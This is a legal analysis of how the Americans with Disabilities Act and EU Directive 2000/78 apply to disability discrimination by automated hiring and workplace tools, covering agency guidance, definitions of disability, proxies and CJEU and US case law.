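# Disability discrimination by automated decisions under the Americans with Disabilities Act and EU Directive 2000/78

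## The two laws and the automated decisions they reach

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) is the main American law against disability discrimination. Its nearest counterpart in the European Union is Council Directive 2000/78/EC (the Directive), adopted in 2000, which bans discrimination in employment on grounds of disability, age, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. When lawmakers wrote these laws, a person usually read job applications. Today an employer may leave much of that reading to an automated decision tool, which is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends people, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Neither law mentions such tools, but both apply to their use because they regulate how an employer selects and treats people, even when the employer uses software to do the selecting.

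### One application, from CV to recruiter

Suppose a man applies for a job as an accounts analyst three years after a stroke. He spent fourteen months in rehabilitation, and he can do the work, though his right hand is slow and his speech is slightly slurred. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) put the average number of candidates per job posting at more than 100 and cite a count of over 250 AI tools on sale to human resources departments.

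The employer's first tool extracts skills and dates from his CV and scores them against the job description. If the scoring rewards continuous employment, his fourteen-month gap lowers his ranking. An employment gap is a proxy, meaning a fact that is not itself a disability but correlates with one, so the software can rank him lower without any information about his stroke. Some employers also use a chatbot at this stage to ask basic screening questions. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA against private employers, described a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant employment gap. Such a chatbot would also reject an applicant who had stopped work for medical treatment.

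If he passes the ranking, the applicant next plays an online game that is supposed to measure memory and attention. Fabris and colleagues explain that a model uses the way candidates play either to estimate a score for each competency or to compare them with people the employer already likes, such as its current staff. The applicant clicks slowly, so if the game is timed, his score will partly reflect how fast he can move his hand.

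A test's content can exclude disabled candidates, as can its controls. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a test called Emotify. Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that the exercise closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may exclude autistic people who could do the job.

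The third stage is a recorded video interview. The candidate answers set questions on camera, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Slurred speech is unrelated to accounting ability, but it may well change the features that the model measures. In a similar example, the EEOC said that software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly.

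Finally, the software combines its information about each candidate into a recommendation, and a recruiter sees a shortlist. The recruiter can disagree with the shortlist but has little chance to consider anyone left off it. Some tools compare applicants with successful current employees. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* points out that this comparison group may include no disabled people, because employers have historically kept them out of many jobs. Screening models are also commonly built to predict length of service. If people with chronic illnesses left their jobs earlier in the past, a model trained on those records may rank similar applicants lower.

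Disabled workers still risk discrimination by automated decisions after they are hired. For instance, an employer may rate staff by keystrokes per minute, and a blind employee who dictates to voice recognition software will look idle.

### How the ADA divides the field

Congress split the ADA into titles, and the title that applies depends on what the organisation behind the tool is doing.

Title I, which covers employment, binds employment agencies, unions and employers with 15 or more employees. Its general rule, in the U.S. Code section *Discrimination*, forbids them to discriminate against a "qualified individual" on the basis of disability in application procedures, hiring, promotion, dismissal, pay, training and other conditions of work. "Qualified" means able to perform the essential functions of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if necessary. The section also lists seven forms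 of discrimination, which apply whether a person or a program applies the criteria. Several are closely relevant to software. An employer may not use criteria that have the effect of discriminating, or take part in a contract that subjects its applicants to discrimination. It must also choose and run tests so that they measure the skill in question and not an applicant's impaired sight, hands or speech, unless the test is meant to measure those.

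Title II covers state and local governments, including all their departments and agencies, so it applies to a county that uses software to decide who gets home care. Title III covers private businesses open to the public, such as hotels, shops, restaurants and clinics, and guarantees disabled people full and equal enjoyment of what they offer. Title III's remedies are more limited, because an individual can ask a court to order a change but only the Attorney General can seek damages, according to Disability Justice's *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)* (2026).

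The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 is older than the ADA and overlaps with it considerably. Its Section 504 bans disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money and in the federal government's own programmes. For example, a state university with federal grants has duties under Title I of the ADA when it screens job applicants, and under both Title II and Section 504 when it ranks applicants for admission. The ADA does not cover the federal government as an employer, but Section 501 of the Rehabilitation Act protects federal staff.

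### How the Directive works

The Directive applies to fewer areas than the ADA. Article 3 limits it to work and vocational training: access to jobs and self-employment (including selection criteria and recruitment conditions), training, working conditions, pay, dismissal, and membership of unions and professional bodies. It has no equivalent of the ADA's Titles II and III for services. Within employment, though, it covers smaller employers than the ADA does, because it sets no minimum number of employees. The European Commission's *Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC)* describes it as applying to all persons in the public and private sectors. A firm of six that subscribes to a CV-ranking service is therefore covered by the Directive but not by Title I, although many American states have disability laws that cover smaller employers.

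An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own laws. Germany implemented Directive 2000/78 through its General Equal Treatment Act of 2006. A rejected applicant in Munich therefore sues under that Act, in a German court. The Directive sets minimum requirements, so a state may give disabled people more protection but not less.

If that court is unsure what the Directive requires, it can put a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), and a national court of last instance generally must. The CJEU interprets the Directive, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. The CJEU's interpretation binds courts in every member state, which must read their own legislation in line with the Directive as far as they can. The CJEU reads the Directive in light of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD),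 which the EU has joined. American courts apply the ADA directly, without a separate implementing statute.

### The vocabulary of both laws

The two systems have rough equivalents for most ideas, but the equivalents do not match exactly.

Disparate treatment is the US term for treating a person worse because of disability. An employer commits it if it sets a ranking tool to discard everyone who discloses a disability. The EU term is direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably on grounds of disability and does not require intent. If a model has learned from past decisions to mark down CVs containing the word "epilepsy", an applicant could argue direct discrimination even though nobody at the company intended that result.

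A neutral rule can also discriminate. In American law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. A minimum typing speed for a job with little typing might qualify because it would reject people with hand impairments far more often than others. In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral provision, criterion or practice puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage without justification. A tool that ranks applicants by how few sick days they took in their last job is a likely example.

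The ADA also has the concept of screening out, in which a test or criterion excludes, or tends to exclude, a disabled individual or a class of disabled people. Because the definition includes individuals, a blind applicant who cannot see a memory game can complain of being screened out without showing how other blind applicants fared.

Both laws let employers defend a criterion. The American defence, business necessity, requires the employer to show that the criterion is job-related and needed, and that no reasonable accommodation would let the person meet it. A company hiring live captioners could probably defend a typing-speed test this way. The European defence, objective justification, requires the criterion to serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An ambulance service might cite patient safety as the aim of a reaction test, but it would then have to show that a test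 that excludes fewer people would not achieve that aim.

Both laws require employers to provide reasonable accommodation. This means changing a job, test or process when a disabled person needs it, for example by letting someone answer a keyboard test aloud. Employers do not have to make changes that would burden them excessively, which is called "undue hardship" in the United States and "disproportionate burden" in the EU.

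A prima facie case is enough evidence to require an answer from the defendant. An applicant might make one by showing that a tool scored his CV well until he added a line about his stroke. Under the Directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that none occurred.

### The guidance of May 2022

On 12 May 2022 the EEOC and the Justice Department each published a guide to hiring software and the ADA. The Justice Department wrote a short overview in plain language, with examples from the state and local employers it oversees. The EEOC's guide was longer, used a question-and-answer format, and also covered existing employees. It described three common ways an employer's use of these tools could break the law.

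One way an employer can violate the ADA is by failing to provide an accommodation that a person needs for the algorithm to rate them fairly and accurately. An applicant can request one by telling the employer that a medical condition may make the test harder, without mentioning the ADA. Telling the software supplier may also be enough. If the supplier runs the test for the employer and ignores the request, the employer is likely responsible even if it did not know about the request.

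An employer can also violate the ADA by screening out someone who could do the job, with an accommodation if the law requires one. The EEOC explained why two common assurances from suppliers don't rule this out. "Bias-free" typically means that the supplier compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to narrow the gap. That does little for disability, because each disability is different, and a person can fail an assessment because of theirs even if other disabled people score well. "Validated" means there is evidence that the tool measures something important for the job. A memory game may do that for most people but not for a blind applicant.

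In one EEOC example, a test correctly predicts that an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder would be easily distracted under typical working conditions. But the law may entitle him to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, and the test does not measure how he would work with those.

An employer can also violate the ADA by using a tool that asks questions likely to reveal a disability, or that amounts to a medical examination, before making a conditional job offer. An employer can break this rule even when the applicant has no disability.

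The Department of Justice addressed the same issues and also warned that technology made fair to people with one disability can still discriminate against people with another. For example, a state transport agency might design its hiring technology to be fair to blind applicants and still violate the ADA because the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

Neither guide was binding. The EEOC wrote that the contents of its guide "do not have the force and effect of law" and that it was announcing no new policy. The Justice Department included a similar disclaimer and reserved the right to rescind or change its guide at will. A judge could find either guide persuasive or disregard it.

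### What happened to the guides

On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed a batch of AI documents from its website (Cullen, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, 2025). They included the ADA guide and its companion tip sheet for workers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts* reported that the agency attributed the removals to the rescission of President Biden's executive orders on AI, including the 2023 order, and that a spokesperson said it was reviewing the documents. That explanation fits the ADA guide only loosely, because the EEOC had published the guide more than a year before the 2023 order.

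The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) described a check in March 2026 that found both the guide and the tip sheet still missing. A landing page on AI and the ADA remained, with a video and broken links. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, hosts a copy of the full guide.

The Justice Department still had its guide on its ADA website in 2026, and the guide still referred readers to the EEOC guide for more detail. The department withdrew eleven ADA documents in March 2025, but according to Jenkins and Vu, these were five documents about COVID-19 and six older guides for businesses. The department's press release announcing the two AI guides is now archived with a warning that the information may be out of date.

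The EEOC changed its enforcement policy later than its website. A plan that named AI in hiring as a priority stayed in force until 4 June 2026, when the commissioners replaced it with the *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). The new plan does not mention AI, and it commits the agency to bringing no more disparate impact lawsuits. It leaves some room for disability cases, since its examples of priority matters include "mass denials of accommodations" and the vulnerable groups it singles out include workers with developmental or intellectual disabilities.

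None of this changed the ADA. An agency cannot repeal an Act of Congress, and the web page the EEOC deleted only explained duties that Congress had already imposed. Each of the EEOC's three warnings rests on a provision in title 42 of the U.S. Code: the duty to accommodate is in section 12112(b)(5), the rule on criteria that screen people out is in 12112(b)(6), and the limits on medical questions are in 12112(d). A claimant can still rely on those provisions, as in 2022. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made the same point to TechTarget about the EEOC's guidance on AI under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. She thought the removals mattered as a sign of changed federal priorities.

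In practice, applicants lose the most. The guide had advised people with a poor score to consider whether a disability had lowered it and, if so, to ask for reassessment in another format. It had also listed a filing deadline, which still applies. Before taking legal action under Title I, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the violation, or 300 days if a state or local employment discrimination law also covers the employer.

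## Who counts as disabled, and when software infers it

To use either law, a rejected applicant usually has to show that they have a disability, that the employer believed they had one, or that somebody close to them has one. American law has made this fairly easy since 2008. EU law is stricter on some points and more generous on others. Both laws become difficult to apply when the only sign of a disability is a pattern in a model.

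### The ADA's three definitions

The *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended* contains three definitions of disability, and a person needs to meet only one. Someone has an actual disability if a physical or mental impairment "substantially limits" a major life activity, such as speaking, concentrating, working or the operation of the brain. Someone has a record of a disability if they had such an impairment in the past. An employer regards someone as disabled if it rejects or dismisses them because of a real or perceived impairment.

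The accounts analyst who had a stroke could probably qualify under any of these definitions. His slow hand and slurred speech are evidence of an actual disability, and his fourteen months of rehabilitation are evidence of a past one. A recruiter who turned him down because of his speech would have regarded him as disabled.

Before 2008, many claims failed on the question of whether the claimant was disabled. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court took the benefits of treatment into account, so a person whose tablets controlled her seizures might not count as disabled. In *Toyota v. Williams* (2002), it required an impairment that "prevents or severely restricts" activities central to most people's daily lives. According to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers on the Final Rule Implementing the ADA Amendments Act*, Congress found that these readings had excluded people with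 epilepsy, diabetes, multiple sclerosis, major depression and bipolar disorder.

The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 rejected both rulings. Courts must now interpret "disability" broadly and ignore the benefits of medication, hearing aids and prosthetics, though they still consider the benefits of ordinary glasses. A condition that comes and goes, or is in remission, is a disability if it would be substantially limiting when active. This helps people whose conditions are not visible at an interview. For example, an applicant with bipolar disorder may have been well for two years but still have a gap in her CV from the year before that. The EEOC lists bipolar disorder among the conditions that should easily qualify, along with autism, cancer, epilepsy and post-traumatic stress disorder. It sets no minimum duration, so effects that last less than six months can be enough.

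The record definition also covers people wrongly classified as having a disability, such as someone once mistakenly labeled as having a learning disability. This could matter if a model uses a database that still contains the error.

Congress changed the "regarded as" definition the most. A claimant once had to prove that the employer believed the impairment was substantially limiting. Now the claimant need only prove that the employer acted because of an actual or perceived impairment, however slight its effects. The exception is an impairment that is both minor and transitory (lasting six months or less). This exception is judged objectively, so an employer that rejects someone for bipolar disorder cannot use it by saying it thought the condition was minor.

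Under the ADA, employers do not owe reasonable accommodation to people who qualify as disabled only because someone regards them as disabled. This has little effect on a person with no impairment, but it can disadvantage an applicant with a slight hand tremor that does not substantially limit him. He can sue if an employer rejects him because of the tremor, but he has no right to extra time on a typing test, even if the tremor slows his typing.

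A claimant under any of the definitions must also be "qualified", so a case can depend on which functions of the job are essential. Courts must consider the employer's judgement on this, and a job description written before the employer advertised or interviewed counts as evidence. This helps an employer that wrote down "types 60 words a minute" in advance much more than one that used a model and learned afterwards that steady eye contact goes with good performance reviews.

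### How the CJEU built its definition

The Directive bans disability discrimination without defining disability, so the CJEU had to define it. *Discrimination on the Grounds of Disability* (Mercat-Bruns, 2024) traces that definition through the cases.

In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the CJEU held that "disability" in the Directive must have the same meaning throughout the EU. It defined disability as a limitation that results from a physical, mental or psychological impairment, hinders participation in professional life and is likely to last a long time. Sickness as such did not qualify, because courts could not add to the Directive's closed list of grounds by analogy. Mercat-Bruns calls this a medical model because it locates the cause of the problem in the person's body.

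The EU then joined the CRPD. The convention describes disabled people as including those with long-term impairments that, "in interaction with various barriers", may hinder their full participation in society. On this social model, a barrier such as a staircase is as much a part of the disability as the person's impairment. The CRPD ranks below the EU treaties but above directives. A worker cannot sue on it directly, because the CJEU has held that its provisions are not precise and unconditional enough. Instead, it influences how courts interpret the Directive.

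In *HK Danmark* (2013), the CJEU added interaction with barriers to its definition of disability. It held that an illness, curable or not, can be a disability if it causes a long-term limitation. The court also held that the impairment need only hinder someone's work, so a person who can still work part-time may be disabled.

In *Kaltoft* (2014), the CJEU held that obesity could be a disability if it caused a long-term limitation that met the *HK Danmark* definition, for instance by reducing mobility. It did not matter whether the worker had contributed to the condition. American law is narrower here. In *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Company* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied its rule that obesity is an impairment only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it.

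In *Daouidi* (2016), an employer dismissed a worker who was temporarily unable to work after dislocating a joint. The CJEU said that a limitation can be long-term if, at the time of the alleged discrimination, the person has no clear prognosis of short-term recovery or the incapacity is likely to be significantly prolonged. National courts decide this from objective evidence such as medical certificates. EU law therefore puts more weight than American law on how long the condition will last and on documentary proof of it.

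The CJEU has not applied the social model consistently. In *Z.* (2014), it held that a woman who could not carry a pregnancy was not disabled under the Directive, although her employer had refused her paid leave after the birth of her child. Mercat-Bruns criticises the court for ignoring how her impairment interacted with barriers around her. In *HR Rail* (2022), the court readily found a disability where a health condition prevented a worker from performing the essential functions of his job.

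### Protection through someone else's disability

The ADA forbids an employer to deny someone a job or benefit because of the "known disability" of a person with whom the employer knows they have a relationship. The clause apparently stems partly from testimony in Congress about a woman whose employer fired her after her son, who had AIDS, moved in with her. The disabled person need not be a relative, but the employer must know of a particular disabled person. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. STME, LLC* (2019), a massage business had fired Kimberly Lowe because she would not cancel a trip to Ghana, where the owner feared she would catch Ebola. The court rejected the association claim because Lowe's connection to strangers she might meet abroad was too remote.

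The ADA's duty to accommodate applies only to the known limitations of an applicant or employee who is disabled. It does not cover people associated with a disabled person, so a mother cannot use it to get different hours because of her son's disability.

The Directive has no association clause, but the CJEU reached a similar result in *Coleman* (2008). Coleman cared for her disabled child, and her employer refused her the flexible hours it gave to parents of non-disabled children. The CJEU held that treating an employee worse because of her child's disability is direct discrimination. It reasoned that the Directive protects against discrimination on certain grounds and does not limit that protection to a particular category of person. However, it remarked that the article on reasonable accommodation applied only to disabled people.

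The CJEU's *Bervidi* (2025) went further on both points. The claimant, G.L., monitored an underground station for an Italian company. Her son needed extensive care, including a programme at a fixed time in the afternoon, so she repeatedly asked for a permanent post with fixed hours, even at a lower grade. The company gave her a fixed workplace and a better schedule than colleagues on rotating shifts, but only provisionally. In 2019 she sued for a permanent shift from 8:30 to 15:00 and compensation, and lost twice in the Rome courts. The company dismissed her in October 2022, during the litigation. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation then asked the CJEU whether *Coleman* extended to indirect discrimination.

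The CJEU held on 11 September 2025 that the ban on indirect discrimination protects an employee who suffers such discrimination because she gives her disabled child the help that enables the child to receive primary care. The court relied on the Directive's wording, which prohibits any discrimination "whatsoever" on the listed grounds, and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the CRPD.

Second, the court held that the employer must provide such an employee with reasonable accommodation, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. It distinguished *Coleman* because accommodation had not been at issue there and neither the Charter nor the CRPD bound the EU at the time. It added that without a duty to adapt working conditions, the ban on indirect discrimination would lose much of its effect. Spinoy (2026), in *Bervidi*, welcomes this "seeming change in position" and notes that the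 scholars Lisa Waddington and Andrea Broderick had criticised *Coleman* for falling short of the CRPD.

The Italian courts must still decide whether permanent fixed hours would have burdened the company too much. The CJEU also declined to define "caregiver", finding the question inadmissible because the term came from national law and the Italian court had not explained why it needed a definition to decide the case. It is therefore unclear whether people who care for a partner or an elderly parent are protected. The argument that protection follows the ground of disability would cover them, but the court also relied heavily on the rights of children, which would not apply to their situation.

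### A model that predicts illness in a healthy person

Suppose an employer buys a tool that estimates how many days each applicant will be absent over the next five years. It predicts many absences for a healthy woman, and the employer rejects her.

American appeals courts have already considered decisions like this made by people. Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years when the railway BNSF took over its operations and invited him to apply for a job. His body mass index was 47.5, and BNSF did not hire anyone with an index of 40 or above for jobs around heavy machinery. It feared that he would develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease and suddenly collapse. The Seventh Circuit ruled for BNSF. The ADA protects a person regarded as "having" an impairment, and the company's doctor had declared that he did not believe Shell had any of the three conditions. The Eleventh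 Circuit had likewise rejected the "regarded as" claim in Lowe's Ebola case because her employer thought she was healthy when it fired her.

The EEOC's *Brief of the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2019) argued the opposite, in support of Shell. A lower court had called it "facially illogical" to let an employer reject people for illnesses they might develop but not for the same illnesses once they had them. The EEOC's compliance manual also gave an example in which the law protected an applicant who lost a job offer because of a genetic susceptibility to colon cancer. (A separate statute, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, now restricts employers' use of genetic information.) The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument, partly because other EEOC guidance excluded a predisposition to disease from the definition of impairment. Judge Jordan,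 who agreed with the result in Lowe's case, wrote that the EEOC's position "makes a lot of sense" as policy.

A pure forecast probably does not "regard" anyone as disabled under current American law. The applicant's best chance is to show that the forecast depends on a present condition. If the tool raised her score because she takes medication for high blood pressure, she can argue that the employer acted on an impairment she already has. She could cite the Ninth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. BNSF Railway Company* (2018). Russell Holt had injured his back four years before BNSF offered him a job as a patrol officer. Two doctors and a chiropractor found no current limitations, but BNSF demanded a scan that would have cost him more than $2,500 and withdrew the offer when he did not get one. The court held that BNSF had regarded him as disabled by assuming he had a back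 impairment.

Holt's case has limits as a precedent for software, because he had told BNSF about a real injury. Still, it suggests that what a model is designed to estimate could decide a case. A supplier could use almost the same data to produce a score for an applicant's "probability of depression", which describes her present health, or for her "expected absence", which describes her future. The second score would be easier to defend.

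Under the Directive, the employer would argue that a healthy person has no limitation, let alone a long-term one, and that *Chacón Navas* bars courts from adding "risk of illness" to the list of grounds. The applicant would answer that the employer treated her worse on the ground of disability, even though the disability lay in the future. The UN committee that monitors the CRPD supports her in its General Comment No. 6 (2018), which includes people with a disposition to a future disability and people presumed to be disabled. The committee's views do not bind the CJEU, but the court cited them in *Bervidi*.

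### A disability that nobody knows about

Suppose a woman has early Parkinson's disease and has told no one. She plays an online assessment game, and the model lowers her score because her mouse movements are irregular. The employer sees only the final score, 41 out of 100.

Under the ADA she very likely has an actual disability, because the disease limits her neurological function whether or not the employer knows about it. She can therefore challenge the game as a test that screens her out, since that provision does not mention the employer's knowledge. The duty to accommodate, however, covers only "known" limitations, so she has a weak claim that the employer should have adapted the game when she never asked it to.

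It is harder to determine whether the employer regarded her as disabled. The Ninth Circuit's rule weighs against her because it requires proof that the employer knew of an impairment or perceived one, and nobody here thought about her health. The model has learned to associate certain movements with low ratings, without classifying applicants as sick or well. In the decided cases, the parties could investigate what a company doctor or an owner believed, but it is not obvious that a score of 41 counts as a belief.

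Her best reply is that an employer can only perceive applicants through whatever it uses to assess them. The ADA would apply if a recruiter had noticed her tremor and rejected her for it, and it would be odd if a company could avoid this by using software to detect the tremor instead. The reply is convincing if the supplier built the tool to detect tremors or if the tool's output names a condition. It is much weaker if the tool only measures mouse movements, because "perceiving" an impairment would then mean little more than reacting to one of its effects.

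The dispute matters more to a healthy man who moves his mouse in the same way. He has no actual disability, so in the United States he can rely only on the "regarded as" definition. If the tool labelled him "possible Parkinson's" and the employer rejected him because of the label, he should qualify. If it only lowered his score, the test probably assessed him badly but did not discriminate against him on the basis of disability.

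The Directive does not mention perceived disability. The man's best argument, from *Coleman* and *Bervidi*, is that if protection depends on the ground of discrimination and not the category of person, a mistaken belief about disability should be enough. The employer would reply that both cases involved a child who really was disabled. The woman with Parkinson's must show that her impairment hinders her in professional life, even though her symptoms are still mild. She could argue that the game is itself one of the barriers in the *HK Danmark* definition. After *Daouidi* she would also need medical evidence, though this could come from an examination after the rejection. The employer's ignorance would not defeat a claim of indirect discrimination, which depends on the effect of the criterion.

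### A scheduling tool and the parent of a disabled child

A shop uses software that scores staff by how often they accept late or short-notice shifts, and it gives the best hours to the highest scorers. One employee refuses every shift after three o'clock because he takes his disabled daughter to therapy. His score drops, so he gets fewer hours and less pay.

Although the software does not treat him as disabled, he can still claim under the ADA's association clause if he shows that the employer knew about his daughter and that her disability was a determining factor in the decision. The employer would say that the tool penalises every refused shift equally, whatever the reason. His best answer is that he told his manager why he was refusing shifts and the company went on cutting his hours. That proves the company knew, but probably not that it acted because of his daughter's disability. His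 case would be stronger if the company had fed a "family carer" field from its personnel records into the model and the model had learned to lower his score because of it.

In the EU his position is far stronger. *Bervidi* also concerned a parent who could not work rotating shifts, and a claim of indirect discrimination does not depend on what the employer knew or its software inferred. He can argue that the scoring rule puts parents like him at a particular disadvantage and that the shop must accommodate him. The shop's best defence would be that it has to staff its evenings and that exempting him would shift unpopular hours onto a small team. It might also dispute whether his help enables his daughter to receive her primary care, as the ruling requires. A national court would have to weigh these points, but it could consider a smaller change than the permanent post G.L. wanted, such as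 having the shop stop counting refused afternoon shifts against him.

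## Decisions made because of disability, directly or through a proxy

If a manager writes "no epileptics" in an email and rejects an applicant for having epilepsy, the applicant can sue for disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the EU. The two laws differ when software lowers the applicant's score and nobody at the company knows why, because American courts usually look for a motive, which the CJEU does not require.

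### What an American claimant has to prove

A claimant who is disabled and qualified for the job must still show that the employer treated her worse on the basis of disability, so the dispute in a disparate treatment case is often about causation. Many federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, require "but-for" causation, meaning that the employer would have decided differently if she had not been disabled, even if disability was not the only cause.

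Employers rarely admit to discrimination, so courts commonly use the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant first makes a prima facie case. The employer then gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for its decision. The claimant can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003) shows why it is difficult to tell whether a decision was made because of disability when the decision-maker did not know about the disability. Joel Hernandez had worked for the company for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine in 1991 and had to resign. His file gave the reason as "discharge for personal conduct". More than two years later he applied to return and enclosed a letter from an Alcoholics Anonymous counsellor saying he was in recovery. Joanne Bockmiller reviewed the application, looked up his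 file and rejected him. She testified that the company did not rehire people it had dismissed for misconduct, and that she had not known he was a former addict.

The Ninth Circuit held that the company could not lawfully apply its no-rehire rule to rehabilitated addicts whose only offence was a positive test. It noted that such a rule might leave the decision-maker unaware that she was breaking the law. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling because the Ninth Circuit had confused disparate treatment with disparate impact, a claim Hernandez had raised too late. Disparate treatment depends on whether the disability "actually motivated" the decision, and the Court considered a neutral no-rehire rule a legitimate reason by definition. In a footnote, it added that if Bockmiller truly did not know about the disability, it could not have been even part of her reason.

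The footnote is about motive, which a claimant does not have to prove when she argues that a test screens her out. The law firm Wiggin's *Supreme Court Decides ADA Case with Mixed Results* reads the footnote too broadly, as suggesting that an employer cannot violate the ADA if it is unaware of the disability.

Hernandez had some evidence of pretext. The company had told the EEOC that it rejected him for his "demonstrated drug use" and the lack of evidence that he had recovered, which did not match Bockmiller's account. An applicant rejected by software will seldom find a discrepancy like this, because the recruiter and the company can both truthfully say that the recruiter saw a score of 41 and that the company interviews people who score above 60.

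She can reply that a cut-off score is unlike the no-rehire rule because the calculation behind it may use disability, whereas the rule plainly did not mention addiction. This helps her if disability is one of the inputs. Otherwise, she needs evidence of the motives of the people who chose the tool. Even an audit warning the employer that the tool marks down people with speech impairments might not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court distinguished between adopting a policy because of its effect on a group and adopting it in spite of that effect. An employer that kept the tool because it was cheap would say that it did so in spite of the effect on people with speech impairments.

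### Direct discrimination without intent

Under Article 2 of the Directive, a court compares the claimant's treatment with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow the claimant to compare herself with a hypothetical applicant. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that she does not have to prove moral wrongdoing, so direct discrimination covers more cases than disparate treatment.

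A claimant may not need to identify a culpable person either. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that the Directive says there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination", whereas Australian law applies only when a "person" discriminates. She imagines a paper scoring form that deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school. The employer is liable whatever the scorer was thinking, and she argues that the result should be the same when software does the scoring.

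Employers have few defences to direct discrimination. The main one is Article 4 of the Directive, which allows a difference in treatment if a characteristic related to disability is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, the aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. A bus company can require its drivers to see the road, but it could not reject a driver with a facial disfigurement because passengers might dislike his appearance. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a case about a headscarf, the CJEU held that customers' wishes are not a genuine occupational requirement.

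The accuracy of a prediction is not a defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*). By the same reasoning, an employer could not excuse a tool that deducts points for epilepsy by proving that employees with epilepsy take more sick leave.

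### When a proxy counts as the disability itself

Most tools probably have no input labelled "disability", so a claimant will often have to argue that the tool used a proxy for it. American law offers little support for that argument. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that a decision based on years of service is not a decision based on age, even though older workers tend to have served longer. The Court left open whether an employer would be liable for targeting people near their pensions because it assumes they are old. It cited *Hazen* in *Raytheon* when it rejected the idea that acting on misconduct related to a disability is the same as acting on the disability.

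An American claimant therefore has the strongest case if she can show that somebody chose the proxy to target disabled people. That is hard to show when a model found the correlation by itself, though job applicants suing the software company Workday allege discrimination through proxies. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear American legal test for such variables and proposes a comparative one. Under that test, the fairer of two equally predictive tools is the one whose variables, taken together, are a weaker proxy for membership in a protected group.

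The CJEU treats some proxies as the protected ground itself. The classic case is *Dekker* (1990), summarised in *Case C-177/88 Dekker* on the human rights guide inimoigustegiid.ee. Ms Dekker applied to teach at a training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee recommended her as the most suitable candidate, but the board refused to appoint her because nobody would reimburse the centre for her maternity benefits. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job on grounds of pregnancy, and that the centre could not justify it by the cost.

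In later cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected ground. It applied this test to disability in *VL v Szpital Kliniczny*, summarised in *Judgment in Case C-16/19* (2021). A hospital in Kraków wanted more of its staff to submit disability certificates because each one reduced what it owed to a state disability fund. It offered a monthly allowance to workers who submitted a certificate after a staff meeting in 2013. Thirteen workers received the allowance, but sixteen others, including VL, did not, because they had submitted their certificates earlier.

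Everyone in the dispute was disabled, but the CJEU held that the Directive also prohibits discrimination between disabled people. An employer therefore cannot defend an automated decision tool that penalises deaf applicants by pointing out that it scores wheelchair users well. The date could be inextricably linked to disability if it made the allowance impossible to obtain for a clearly identified group, namely the workers whose disabilities the hospital already knew about. If the Polish court found the date neutral, it would have to consider indirect discrimination, because people with visible disabilities might have had to submit certificates sooner.

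### How close the overlap must be

The CJEU has never said how closely a proxy must match a protected ground. In a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis asked whether the overlap had to be nearly 100 per cent or whether 90 or 80 would be enough. British courts require "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men were disadvantaged by the difference, so it was direct discrimination, even though it did not affect men under 60 or over 64.

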